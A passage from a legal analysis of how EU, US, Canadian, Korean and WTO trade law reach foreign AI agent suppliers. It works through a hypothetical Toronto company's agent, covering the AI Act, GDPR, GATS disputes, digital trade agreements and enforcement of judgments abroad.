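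The Commission has since taken a middle position in its guidelines on the Act's transparency rules. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) reports that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use in the EU should not on its own bring a foreign provider under the Act. A foreign deployer is covered if it foresees that people will see or use the output in the EU. This would leave the menu outside the Act. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and they interpret only Article 50. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) postponed their application until formal adoption, which was to take place once every translation was ready. The Commission has since published the guidelines on its website in 23 languages.

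The Act also doesn't define what it means to use an output. Suppose the company sold its agent only in North America, and the New Jersey client's agent emailed the Polish guesthouse to ask about a room. The Act counts content as output, and the guidelines treat a deepfake posted online as covered if the person who posted it foresaw that it would reach people in the EU. By that reasoning, the email is used in Poland if the owner reads and answers it there, even though receiving an email may not look like using an AI system's output. This reading also fits the rule's purpose, because disclosure would protect the recipient.

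The company could reply that only the client uses what his agent writes, and no court has ruled on this point. If the company advertises an agent that books travel worldwide, it would have a harder time arguing that the email was unforeseeable.

### The timetable after the 2026 changes

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its obligations begin in stages. The July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

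| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Obligations for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of AI output for systems already on the market before August 2026, and new bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
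| 2 December 2027 | Rules for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment (previously August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device (previously August 2027) |

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules for them take effect are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A supplier that changes its agent every month is unlikely to keep this exemption for long.

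### Which obligations the Toronto agent's acts trigger

The Toronto company's main obligation today comes from Article 50(1), which requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. DLA Piper (2026) lists AI agents among these systems, alongside chatbots and voice assistants.

The guidelines add that an agent should disclose whom it is acting for. When the agent writes to the freelancer in Portugal, it should therefore tell him that it is an AI system acting for a client in Vienna, which would also show him who owes him €300. Article 50(1) itself requires only that people know they are dealing with AI, so the company could contest the extra disclosure. Reed Smith's *Always read the label* notes that an agent may have to identify itself again at key stages, which could frustrate customers.

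Under Article 50(2), the company must also mark the text its agent generates in a way that machines can detect. If it launched the agent before August 2026, this duty began on 2 December.

The stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as those on risk management, accuracy and human oversight, might apply later. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the classification depends on a system's intended use. The Act's list includes systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, under a heading that also covers access to self-employment. The company would probably be selling a high-risk system if it advertised that its agent finds and chooses freelancers, but probably not if it sold a general assistant and told clients not to use it for recruitment. A travel firm that used the assistant to screen job applicants anyway could itself become the provider of a high-risk system. The dosing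 function would be high-risk if it were a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

The AI Act does little about the two mistakes that caused the losses. Unless a system is high-risk, nothing in the Act requires its answers or actions to be correct. The wrong dose would not breach the Act if the client knew she was dealing with AI and the company had marked the text as AI-generated. The cancellations involved no conversation with a person, so the disclosure duty would not apply to them. The guesthouse owner is an affected person under Article 2, but that does not give her a claim for the €20,000.

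A breach of Article 50 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones.

### Article 3 of the General Data Protection Regulation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers an organisation outside the EU mainly when the organisation handles personal data in connection with offering goods or services, paid or free, to people in the EU, or with monitoring what people do there. If an organisation has an establishment in the EU, the GDPR covers data processing for that establishment's activities, wherever the processing happens.

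Whether a supplier is making an offer to people in the EU depends on much the same evidence as the test in *Pammer*, so a website that they can open is not enough. A user's presence in the EU is not enough either. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, says the GDPR does not cover a news app aimed only at the American market when an American tourist uses it in Europe.

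The Toronto company offers its service to people in Austria, so the GDPR applies to what it does with the Vienna client's data. Her question about a medicine is health data, so the company would normally need her explicit consent to process it. Suppliers sometimes deny that the GDPR covers them. In January 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek told Italy's privacy regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator disagreed and ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data.

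The GDPR's coverage is less clear for people to whom the company offers nothing, such as the guests in the guesthouse's calendar. Article 3 requires an offer to "such data subjects", which could mean the same people whose data the company handles, or anyone in the EU. If it means the same people, the guests would be protected only if the agent monitored them, and opening a calendar once is hardly monitoring. The broader reading seems better, because the company handles the guests' data only to serve a client in Vienna. If the company kept a pool of freelancers and scored their work over time, that would probably be monitoring on either reading.

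The rented servers in Ireland do not bring the Toronto company under the GDPR, though the Irish hosting business has its own duties. The servers might have brought the company under the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, because that directive covered foreign companies that used equipment in a member state. That was one of the few times lawmakers made server location a test.

### California and South Korea

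California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California and has more than a million monthly visitors or users. Europe rejected accessibility as a test. The user threshold exempts small foreign suppliers, including the Toronto company unless its agent becomes very popular. Providers must offer a free tool for detecting content their systems make, and must label images, video and audio. The Act does not cover text, which is most of what the company's agent produces. According to Forkast, it took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's transparency rules.

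South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. American courts adopted a similar effects test for foreign cartels in 1945, but they also required that the company intended the effect. Under the Korean wording, a single subscriber in Seoul could be enough, even if the company never sought Korean clients. The company would then have to tell that subscriber in advance that the service uses generative AI. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

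### The duty to appoint a representative

Some of these laws also require a foreign company to appoint a representative, a person or firm within the territory whom the authorities can contact.

| Law | Who must appoint a representative | The Toronto company |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 27 | Foreign organisations covered by Article 3, unless their processing is occasional, low-risk and involves no large-scale use of sensitive data | Yes, because it regularly handles clients' data |
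| AI Act, Article 22 | Foreign providers of high-risk systems, once the rules for those systems apply | Only if its agent is high-risk |
| AI Act, Article 54 | Foreign providers of general-purpose models, with an exception for most open-source ones | No, but its American developer probably must |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Foreign companies above thresholds such as a million daily users in Korea | No |

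Articles 22 and 54 impose the duty only on the providers in the table, although Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide* describes it as applying to foreign suppliers in general.

The representative's role differs from law to law. Under the AI Act, it keeps documents for the authorities and must end its mandate if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules. Under the GDPR, it is mainly a point of contact, and an English court held in 2021 that people cannot sue it in place of the company it represents.

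### Counting the rules that reach abroad

In *Where EU digital law stops*, Schrepel (2026) read the scope provisions of 34 EU digital laws and found 273 rules that bring a company under a law, exclude it or determine which member state is responsible for it. Of these, 72 are exclusions, for example for research or very small businesses, and 36 determine which member state is responsible.

Schrepel then identified eight connecting factors. Establishment in the EU is still the most common, with 52 rules, but twenty of the 34 laws also reach companies with no establishment there. Only the AI Act has a rule based on where a system's output is used. Twelve laws require a representative, which Schrepel calls the fastest-spreading clause in EU digital law.

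None of the five laws in his collection from 2000 to 2015 reached a company without an EU establishment. The change was less sudden than this suggests, because the 1995 data protection directive already reached such companies and required them to appoint a representative. The count also weights a narrow exemption the same as a rule that covers a large share of the world's software companies, and it does not show how often regulators have used these powers.

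### Do these laws reach too far?

A company that charges €30 a month has good reason to object to these laws. It has no vote in Austria or South Korea, and every new country can add a representative, a legal review and another set of notices. It may respond by refusing clients from smaller markets, who then lose a useful service. Larger companies sometimes follow EU rules everywhere, because running two versions costs more than running one. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. Clients in New Jersey may benefit, but EU lawmakers then shape products for people who did not elect them.

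The usual reply is that a company that chooses to sell in a country should follow the same rules as its local competitors. If Austrian suppliers had to disclose that their agents are AI and the Toronto company did not, suppliers would have a reason to move abroad and clients would lose the protection. This argument is convincing for laws that apply when a company makes an offer to people in the country, as under the GDPR's main test and point (a) of the AI Act, because the company can predict which laws will apply and decline the business.

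The reply is weaker for point (c) of the AI Act. Schrepel describes a Californian company that sells software for screening job applicants to an employer in Texas, which uses the scores to fill a post in Paris. The employer chose to hire in France and can fairly be held to the Act, but the Californian company made no such choice and may never learn about the Paris post. The Commission's foreseeability test would protect the company, but the guidelines containing it cover only the transparency rules, and recruitment software falls under the high-risk rules.

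## Trade treaties and a country's right to refuse a foreign agent

When a country's law treats a foreign supplier unfairly, the supplier's government may be able to object under a trade treaty. Trade treaties limit what the client's country may demand, for example by holding it to a promise to open a market, but they do not determine whose law governs an AI agent. If Austria broke such a promise by banning the Toronto company's agent, an Austrian judge would still apply the ban as Austrian law, but Canada could bring a case at the WTO.

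The company cannot bring that case itself, because only governments can use the WTO's dispute system. It can seldom rely on the treaty in an ordinary court either. The EU's Court of Justice has generally refused to judge EU laws by WTO rules, and in the United States only the federal government can challenge a state law for breaking WTO rules. The company therefore has to persuade Canadian officials that a €30 agent justifies a dispute with the EU or the United States.

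### How the GATS works

The main treaty is the GATS, which dates from 1995 and binds all 166 WTO members. It also covers the rules of states and provinces, so the United States answers for New Jersey's licensing law. The GATS divides trade in services into four modes:

| Mode | Who crosses the border | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cross-border supply | Only the service | The company advises the Vienna client from Toronto |
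| 2. Consumption abroad | The client | She subscribes while on holiday in Toronto |
| 3. Commercial presence | The supplier, by setting up a business | The company opens an office in Vienna |
| 4. Presence of people | The supplier's staff | An engineer flies in to train a travel firm's clerks |

In almost every sector, Article II requires a member to treat suppliers from all other members equally, so Austria cannot admit American agents while refusing Canadian ones. Article V makes an exception for regional blocs such as the EU, which allows Austria to favour an Irish supplier over a Canadian one. A Canadian-owned company in Ireland shares that advantage if it does substantive business there. A subsidiary with staff in Dublin would qualify, but one with only a registered address might not.

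UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, explains that most of the stricter duties apply only where a member has made a commitment in its schedule. A schedule lists the sectors a member has promised to open, with separate entries for each mode. In these entries, "none" means the member has kept no limits, so the sector is fully open, while "unbound" means it has promised nothing.

In a sector with commitments, three articles matter most:

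- Article XVI, on market access, prohibits six kinds of limit, such as a quota on suppliers or transactions, unless the member listed the limit in its schedule.
- Article XVII, on national treatment, requires a member to treat foreign services and suppliers no worse than its own "like" ones.
- Article VI, on domestic regulation, requires a member to administer its rules reasonably and impartially. New licensing requirements may not undermine a commitment in ways that other members could not have expected when the member made it.

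In 2021, 67 WTO members, including Canada, the EU and the United States, agreed to go a little further than Article VI of the GATS and base licensing decisions on objective and transparent criteria, but they did not agree that a licensing rule must be no stricter than necessary.

Article XIV lets a member break any of these rules when necessary for certain purposes, including protecting public morals or human health and enforcing laws against fraud or laws that protect privacy. Under the article's opening words, in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, the member may not apply such a measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries.

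### Antigua's case against the American gambling laws

US–Gambling (DS285) is the closest precedent for a ban on a remote service. Antigua and Barbuda, a small Caribbean country, licensed companies that took bets from Americans by telephone and over the internet. By Antigua's account, the industry's revenue in 1999 was more than a tenth of the country's economic output. American federal laws, including the Wire Act of 1961, prohibited these bets, and in 2003 Antigua complained to the WTO. The WTO Appellate Body issued the final ruling in *United States – Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services* (2005).

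The judges first had to decide whether the United States had promised to open its gambling market. Its schedule contained an open entry for "other recreational services (except sporting)". In its appeal, the USTR, the American government's trade office, argued that "sporting" included betting, so no commitment covered gambling. The judges found the ordinary meaning of the words unclear, so they turned to a list of sectors that members had used when drafting their schedules. That list referred to a UN classification, which puts gambling under recreational services, separate from sport. They concluded that the United States had opened gambling, probably by accident. Its negotiators' private intentions did not change this, because a schedule represents what all the members agreed.

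The judges then asked whether a ban is one of the limits that Article XVI prohibits. The article covers numerical limits, but the American laws contained no number. The judges reasoned that a complete ban on remote supply allows no suppliers and no bets, which makes it a quota of zero. The laws counted as a prohibited limit even though they also stopped American companies.

This part of the ruling alarmed people who want governments to be free to ban harmful services. Our World Is Not for Sale, a campaign network, calls it a severe constraint on regulators, and Public Citizen, an American consumer group, sees broad implications for bans on any harmful activity. Irwin and Weiler (2008) accept the judges' interpretation but criticise their reasoning as too focused on the wording and too reluctant to consider policy. They point out that if a similar measure had applied to goods, Antigua would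 have had to show discrimination.

The critics are right that a country can be bound by a promise it made before a harmful service existed. But if Article XVI did not cover total bans, a member could not limit foreign suppliers to ten yet could exclude them all. The judges' reading avoids that result, and the exceptions in Article XIV can still protect legitimate bans.

The American defence under Article XIV mostly succeeded. The judges accepted that American concerns about money laundering, fraud, and gambling by children and addicts were matters of public morals and public order. The first panel had found the laws unnecessary because the United States had not discussed milder solutions with Antigua. The Appellate Body disagreed because talks with an uncertain result are not an alternative means of protection.

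The defence failed because the United States could not show that its ban applied equally to American and Antiguan companies. Another statute, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races across state lines. A second panel found in 2007 that the United States had still not fixed the problem.

Antigua then asked for permission to retaliate by $3.44 billion a year, and the United States proposed $500,000. In December 2007 the arbitrators allowed $21 million a year, because they assumed that the United States could have complied by opening only remote betting on horse races. Antigua imports too little for its tariffs to hurt the American economy, so the arbitrators let it suspend its protection of American intellectual property instead. Antigua received formal authorisation in 2013, but the United States has still not opened its market.

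The United States used a procedure in the GATS to withdraw its gambling commitment, and offered the EU, Canada and others new commitments in different sectors as compensation. A country that regrets opening a sector to AI agents could do the same, but it would have to negotiate the compensation.

### How a panel classifies a new kind of service

Commitments written in the 1990s do not mention AI agents, but that alone does not exclude them. In a case about China's rules on publications and recordings (DS363, 2009), the Appellate Body held that a commitment on distributing sound recordings covered distribution over the internet, because it used general terms whose coverage can change over time. The gambling panel had taken a similar view of the means of delivery.

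Choosing the sector is harder. China–Electronic Payment Services (DS413) shows how a panel does this when a service has many parts. In 2010 the United States complained that China favoured its own bank card network, UnionPay, over networks such as Visa and Mastercard. A card network passes messages between banks, authorises each payment, calculates what the banks owe one another and helps them settle. China had made commitments on "payment and money transmission services", including card payments, but argued that clearing and settlement belonged in a different sector, where it had made no commitments.

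The panel rejected this in 2012. It treated the network's work as one integrated service, because a card payment cannot be completed without every part of that work. It then classified the whole service by its purpose, in the payment sector.

The United States won on classification, but China's schedule still contained no market access commitment for payment services supplied from abroad, so the American networks had no right to serve China purely from outside. The panel found against some rules that favoured UnionPay, such as the requirement that cards issued in China carry its logo. It did not accept that UnionPay had a monopoly on all card transactions in Chinese currency.

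### Is a dose a medical service or a computer service?

The Toronto company would like its agent to count as a computer service, because countries have opened that sector widely. It could argue that a general-purpose agent is software, sold as one product at one price, and that the client uses it for whatever she likes, as she would a spreadsheet.

The payments case suggests a different answer. Data processing was part of what a card network did, but the panel classified the network by its purpose. Similarly, an agent that works out how much of a medicine a client should take uses computing only as a means of giving the medical advice the client wants. Several EU trade agreements, including the one with South Korea, expressly treat hosting an application as a computer service but classify the banking or other service it delivers separately.

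The agent's tasks also do not depend on one another as the parts of a card payment do. The client can get a dose without booking a room. It therefore makes more sense to classify each task separately, much as the EU's Court of Justice divided the aligner treatment between Germany and Austria.

The company's one good reply is that the UN classification behind most schedules describes general medical services as the work of doctors, and no doctor takes part here. A panel might then look for a wider health category, or it might accept that the advice is a computer service, since every service must belong to exactly one sector. No panel has decided this for AI.

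### What Canada, the EU and the United States have promised

The choice of sector matters because the three schedules treat the two candidates so differently. The table covers mode 1, supply from abroad:

| Sector | Canada | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer services | Open | Open | Open |
| Doctors' services | No commitment | Generally unbound | No commitment |
| Legal advice | Mainly on foreign law, with conditions | Mainly on the adviser's home law and international law | Mainly on foreign law, with conditions that vary by state |

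If the dose counts as medical advice, neither Austria nor New Jersey has promised to admit it, so each may apply the licensing rules described earlier, or ban such advice from abroad, without breaching Article XVI or XVII. Canada could complain only about something like favouring suppliers from another country outside the EU over Canadian ones.

Canada might try to rely on mode 2, because the EU generally promises not to stop its residents from going abroad for treatment. It would argue that a client who opens a Toronto company's website has gone to Toronto. Members have never fully settled where mode 1 ends and mode 2 begins online, but the argument is weak because the client never left home. The judges in the gambling case treated remote betting as mode 1.

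If the dose is a computer service, both governments would have to justify a ban, as would the American states that ban AI therapy. Suppose Canada challenged the Illinois ban on behalf of a Toronto company that makes a therapy chatbot. Under the gambling decision, a complete ban on a service in an open sector is a quota of zero, so it would not matter that Illinois also banned chatbots from Chicago. The United States would then rely on Article XIV(b), which covers measures necessary to protect human health.

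That defence would have a good chance of succeeding. WTO judges weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it and how far it restricts trade, then consider whether a less restrictive measure would protect people equally well. Canada could propose supervised exemptions like Utah's, or review by a licensed therapist. Illinois could reply that neither offers the same protection. Its defence would be weaker if it exempted a local company and refused the same terms to a Canadian one, because that would repeat the American mistake over horse racing.

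New Jersey's licensing rule, which a doctor can meet but an agent cannot, is harder to classify. Canada would call it another zero quota, while the United States would call it a qualification requirement under Article VI. The American argument seems better, because the rule limits who may give advice, not how many. Delaware's outright bar on licensing software is closer to a quota.

### Comparing an AI agent with a human supplier

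A country may also restrict AI agents without mentioning foreigners. Suppose Austria had fully opened its translation sector to foreign suppliers but allowed only humans to translate medicine leaflets. The rule would exclude Austrian and Canadian agents equally. Canada could still complain under national treatment if it could compare the Canadian agent with a human Austrian translator, because humans would do most of the translation by local suppliers and AI would do most of the imported translation.

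The comparison applies only to services and suppliers that are "like". In a dispute over Argentina's rules on financial services (DS453, 2016), the Appellate Body explained that likeness is about competition between the services and suppliers. Judges can look at what a service consists of, what clients think of it and how schedules classify it. If a rule distinguishes suppliers only by nationality, judges may presume that the suppliers are like. That presumption does not apply to a rule that distinguishes humans from software.

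For a leaflet, the evidence favours Canada, because the client wants a Portuguese text and compares the agent's price with the freelancer's €300. Austria could answer that a human translator understands the risk and can be held to account for a mistake. An older case about goods, over France's asbestos ban (DS135, 2001), gives this some support. The Appellate Body treated the cancer risk of asbestos as relevant to whether asbestos and its substitutes were like products, partly because the risk affects what buyers want.

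The answer will therefore vary by service. A caller to a crisis line may want a person so much that an agent hardly competes, but few people care whether a person or an agent translated a warranty. Chen proposes that members declare worker-replacing AI unlike worker-assisting AI. This would settle some of the question by agreement, but it would ignore what clients think.

Canada could avoid this comparison by relying on the market access rule in Article XVI. If AI translation from abroad is only one means of delivering translation, then under the gambling panel's reasoning a ban on it is a limit covered by that article, even though human translators abroad may still work for Austrian clients. Austria would have to argue that AI translation is a different service. If that failed, it would need the health exception, which fits translations of medicine leaflets better than translations of warranties.

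National treatment also bears on the duty to appoint a representative in the EU, because that duty falls only on foreign suppliers. Article XVII allows different treatment as long as it does not put foreign suppliers at a competitive disadvantage. The EU can argue that its authorities can visit a company in Vienna but not one in Toronto, and that the representative only makes up for this difference. It can also invoke the exception for measures that secure compliance with other laws, including privacy laws. Canada's complaint would be stronger if the cost of a representative drove small Canadian suppliers out of the EU market while small Austrian rivals paid nothing comparable.

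### What newer trade agreements add

Governments have written rules for digital trade into many agreements since the GATS. Canada and the United States are both parties to CUSMA, their agreement with Mexico, which has been in force since 2020. Unlike the GATS, it opens every covered service sector unless a country has listed an exception. Three of its rules matter for AI agents:

| Rule | What a government may not demand | Main limit |
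|---|---|---|
| Local presence, Article 15.6 | That a supplier open an office or live in the country before serving clients there | Each country's listed exceptions |
| Computing facilities, Article 19.12 | That a company use servers in the country as a condition of doing business there | The general exceptions, and separate rules for finance |
| Source code, Article 19.16 | That a supplier hand over its software's source code, or algorithms in it, as a condition of sale | Regulators and courts may still ask for it in a specific investigation or case |

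The first rule would stop the United States from newly requiring the Toronto company to open an American office to serve its New Jersey client. It does not remove the need for a medical licence, since a licence is not an office. The United States also exempted all state measures that existed when the agreement took effect, including New Jersey's medical licensing law. Illinois and Delaware passed their AI laws later, so the exemption does not cover them.

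People who want to regulate AI have criticized the source code rule most. Policy Options (2026), a Canadian policy magazine, calls it a structural problem for Canada, which has no federal AI statute and was entering talks on the agreement with no binding rules to defend. A law requiring developers to submit every agent's source code before release would probably breach the rule.

The effect is narrower than some critics suggest. A regulator can test an agent by giving it tasks and checking the results, without seeing any code, and it can demand the code when it investigates a particular product. The agreement defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem. It is unclear whether that describes the billions of numbers that a language model learns in training, and nobody has litigated the point. The EU's AI Act has a rule similar to the agreement's exception for investigations,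 letting authorities see a high-risk system's source code only on a reasoned request and after other checks have proved insufficient.

The main trade agreement between Canada and the EU is the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA). Most of it has applied provisionally since 2017, but ten EU countries had still not ratified it in June 2026 (Kroet, 2026, *EU-Canada digital trade agreement could be finalized in autumn, official says*). CETA also opens services unless a party has reserved them. The EU reserved the right to restrict health services supplied from outside its territory and to require suppliers to be physically present. The company therefore gets no more help with its dosing advice from CETA than from the GATS.

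The EU and Canada have since negotiated a separate Digital Trade Agreement. Its aims include preventing unjustified requirements to keep data in one country and forced transfers of source code (Digital Watch's *EU and Canada begin negotiations on a digital trade agreement*). Kroet's *EU, Canada aiming to conclude digital trade agreement by Oct 29-30 summit* (2026) reported in August that the protection of source code, the scope of the agreement and a Canadian request on financial data were still unresolved. Negotiators finished on 30 October 2026, at a summit in Montreal (European Commission's *EU and Canada conclude negotiations on a digital trade agreement* (2026)).

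The agreement still needs approval on both sides. According to Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-European Union Digital Trade Agreement* (2026), it preserves Canada's ability to regulate in areas such as privacy, culture, cybersecurity and finance. For the Toronto company, rules on data and code would be useful mainly as a safeguard, because the company already rents servers in Ireland, and Austria's objection to the dose concerns who may give medical advice.

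### The end of the ban on digital customs duties

A country could make a foreign agent more expensive instead of refusing it. In May 1998, WTO members promised one another not to impose customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they renewed the promise, usually every two years, until it lapsed on 30 March 2026.

*A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) traces how it became harder to renew the promise by World Trade Organization members not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. The promise cost little in 1998, when people traded few products digitally. As films, books and software moved online, some developing countries came to see it as depriving them of tariff revenue and a way to protect young industries. In 2022 India, South Africa, Indonesia and others threatened to block its renewal. In 2024 members agreed that the promise would expire at their next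 ministerial conference or on 31 March 2026, whichever came first.

That conference met in Yaoundé, Cameroon. The United States first sought a permanent ban, then an extension of almost five years, while Brazil and Türkiye would accept only two years. The talks broke up early on Monday 30 March, and the WTO's Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, announced that the moratorium had expired (The Star's *WTO talks hit deadlock on eCommerce duties* (2026)). The moratorium had lapsed twice before, after failed conferences in 1999 and 2003, but Jose notes that disagreement over the moratorium itself did not cause those lapses.

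The legal effect is limited because the moratorium was a political declaration outside the WTO's binding treaties, so no member could have brought a case for breach of it alone. Members also never agreed on what it covered. On the narrowest reading, it applied only to the signal that carries content such as a film, and not to the content itself. On the broadest reading, it covered everything sent over the internet, including services. India, Türkiye and South Africa worried that the broad reading could indirectly commit them to opening sectors that their GATS schedules left unbound.

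A duty on an AI agent would be hard to design. Customs officers would have to decide what crossed the border, when it arrived and what it was worth. They would also have to determine its origin, since a duty usually depends on where a product comes from. The Toronto company's agent has a Canadian supplier, an American model and Irish servers. Jose cites the African Continental Free Trade Area as an early example of a bloc working on this, because its digital protocol makes duty-free treatment depend on rules of origin.

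The EU has long held that the question does not arise for services, because customs duties apply only to goods. A member that taxed only foreign agents would also risk breaching national treatment if it had opened its computer services market. Ordinary consumption taxes avoid that problem, and the moratorium never covered them. The Toronto company already owes Austrian value added tax at 20%, which is €5 of the €30 if the price includes tax.

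Some economists cited by Jose argue that such taxes raise more money than duties would and do less harm to local businesses that rely on imported software. The argument is strong where a tax office can collect from foreign suppliers. It is less persuasive for governments with weak tax systems that rely heavily on customs revenue, though they would also struggle to collect a duty on something customs officers cannot see.

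Two other groups of countries have filled part of the gap. Reuters' *Group of WTO states agrees not to impose e-commerce duties* (2026) reports that 23 WTO members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Mexico, promised not to charge one another e-commerce duties, effective 8 May. The second group's agreement is more ambitious.

### The Agreement on Electronic Commerce

On 28 March, two days before the moratorium lapsed, the second group announced that it would bring its own Agreement on Electronic Commerce into force without waiting for the rest of the WTO. The WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026) lists 40 participants, including Canada, the EU, China and Britain, but not the United States. The total is 66 WTO members if the EU is counted as its 27 member states, which is the figure in IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th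 Ministerial Conference Outcomes*, and 67 in other sources that also count the EU itself.

Article 11 bans customs duties on electronic transmissions between the parties and expressly includes their content. It still allows internal taxes, and the parties will review it in the fifth year. Other provisions deal with matters that an AI agent raises every day:

- A party may not deny the validity of a contract solely because people made it electronically, unless its law provides otherwise. A footnote extends this to contracts made through an automated message system.
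- Each party must have laws against misleading commercial practices online, including false claims about a service's quality or suitability.
- Each party must have a legal framework that protects the personal data of people who use electronic commerce.

These provisions do not open any market to a foreign agent. Article 3 preserves the parties' rights and obligations under the WTO agreements, including their GATS commitments, and Article 22 incorporates the GATS exceptions for health and public morals. The agreement has no rules on where data is located or on access to source code. Article 35 lets the parties negotiate outstanding issues later.

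The agreement will enter into force 30 days after the 45th acceptance. An acceptance by the EU counts as 27, so the EU and 18 others would be enough. The other 39 participants could not reach 45 without the EU. In its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026), dated 13 July, the European Commission asks the EU's governments to approve the agreement, which also needs the European Parliament's consent. Under the proposal, nobody could rely on the agreement directly in EU or national courts. Switzerland has opened a consultation on joining, which runs until 28 January 2027 (Ziegler, *WTO: New agreement on digital trade*, 2026).

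The participants want the WTO to adopt the agreement formally, but that requires every member's consent, which they have not obtained. The dispute is mostly about the WTO's role. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that Pakistan had no problem with the agreement's substance but objected to the group's use of the Director-General and WTO staff without the membership's approval. India feared a precedent, and the United States insisted that the deal was not a WTO agreement.

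The EU defended the arrangement in the EEAS's *EU Statement at the General Council, 14-15 July 2026* (2026), arguing that WTO law does not stop members from applying a negotiated text among themselves. It added that only a ban on duties among all members would work in the long term. The EU seems right on the first point, since the agreement creates no obligations for anyone outside it. India's concern about precedent is still reasonable, because a group that can use the WTO's staff and name without consensus has less reason to seek consensus.

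At the General Council meeting of 5 and 6 October, the United States again argued that the Director-General had no authority to receive the acceptances, and the EU again disagreed (Trade β Blog, *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'*, 2026). The meeting also ended without a decision on the lapsed moratorium, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

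The Toronto company's two clients are protected from customs duties in any event, because CETA bars them between Canada and the EU and CUSMA bars them between Canada and the United States. A client in Brazil or India would not be protected, although neither country has yet imposed a duty.

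## Enforcing a decision against a supplier abroad

If the Vienna client wins her case over the wrong dose, she will have an Austrian judgment for €4,000. A bailiff can use it to seize property in Austria, but the Toronto company has none there, and it only rents its servers in Ireland. Unless the company pays voluntarily, she has to find company money that an EU court can reach, or persuade an Ontario court to enforce the judgment.

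Courts abroad will not collect a regulator's fines, and companies take this into account. Baker McKenzie notes that companies typically put their compliance effort into the countries they target or where they have a physical presence, assets or many customers, since enforcement is more likely there. A supplier with six clients in Austria may therefore ignore an Austrian ruling, even if the ruling is correct.

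### Yahoo and the Paris court

In April 2000 LICRA, a French anti-racism association, complained to Yahoo that people in France could see Nazi memorabilia on its American auction site. Displaying such objects is an offence in France. LICRA gave the company eight days to stop but sued in Paris after five, and a union of Jewish students joined the suit. Yahoo had a French subsidiary with its own website, but the auctions were on yahoo.com, which was in English and ran on servers in California.

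On 22 May the Paris judge, Jean-Jacques Gomez, ordered Yahoo to make it impossible for people in France to reach the Nazi auctions, or pages that defended Nazism or denied its crimes. Yahoo replied that no technology could do this. Gomez put the question to three experts, including Vinton Cerf, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols. The County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000) sets out what they found:

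- Yahoo could identify about 70% of users in France from their IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections to the internet.
- Many of the rest appeared to be abroad because of how they connected. AOL's French customers, for example, seemed to be in Virginia.
- If Yahoo also asked users with ambiguous addresses to declare their nationality, it could filter out nearly 90%.

Cerf dissented on the declaration because people could lie and many would consider the question an invasion of privacy. He also wondered why a French order should require users elsewhere to answer it. At the hearing, he accepted the report's estimates.

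Gomez then gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs (about €15,000) a day. He pointed out that the auction site already showed French-language advertisements to visitors from France, so Yahoo could recognise those visitors and knew it was addressing them. The company could also stop sellers from delivering to French addresses, and it already banned sales of drugs and live animals. Yahoo argued that the order could have no effect in the United States. The judge answered that difficulty in enforcing an order does not deprive a court of jurisdiction to make it.

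Yahoo did not pursue an appeal in France. In December 2000 it asked a federal court in California to declare the French orders unenforceable, and early in 2001 it banned auctions of items that glorify hate groups. Yahoo has always said the ban had nothing to do with the orders. The trial judge ruled for Yahoo in November 2001 on free speech grounds, but an appeals panel reversed the ruling in 2004 because the French associations had too few ties to California.

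Eleven judges of the Ninth Circuit then reheard the case and ended it in *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme* (2006). Eight held that the California court had jurisdiction over the associations, but three of those eight thought the dispute premature, because nobody had asked the French court for a penalty and Yahoo's new policy might satisfy that court. Their votes and those of the three judges who found no jurisdiction made a majority for dismissal, so the free speech ruling did not stand. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2006.

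The eight judges did agree that an American court was extremely unlikely to enforce the French penalty, because of the older rule against enforcing another country's fines rather than because of free speech. American courts ask whether a judgment punishes an offence against the public or gives a private person a civil right. Compensation for an injured client is clearly the second kind. An American court cannot refuse to enforce a private judgment because American law is different, unless the foreign result is repugnant to public policy. The judges cited a Colorado court that recognised a Belgian judgment despite Belgium's thirty-year time limit for suing.

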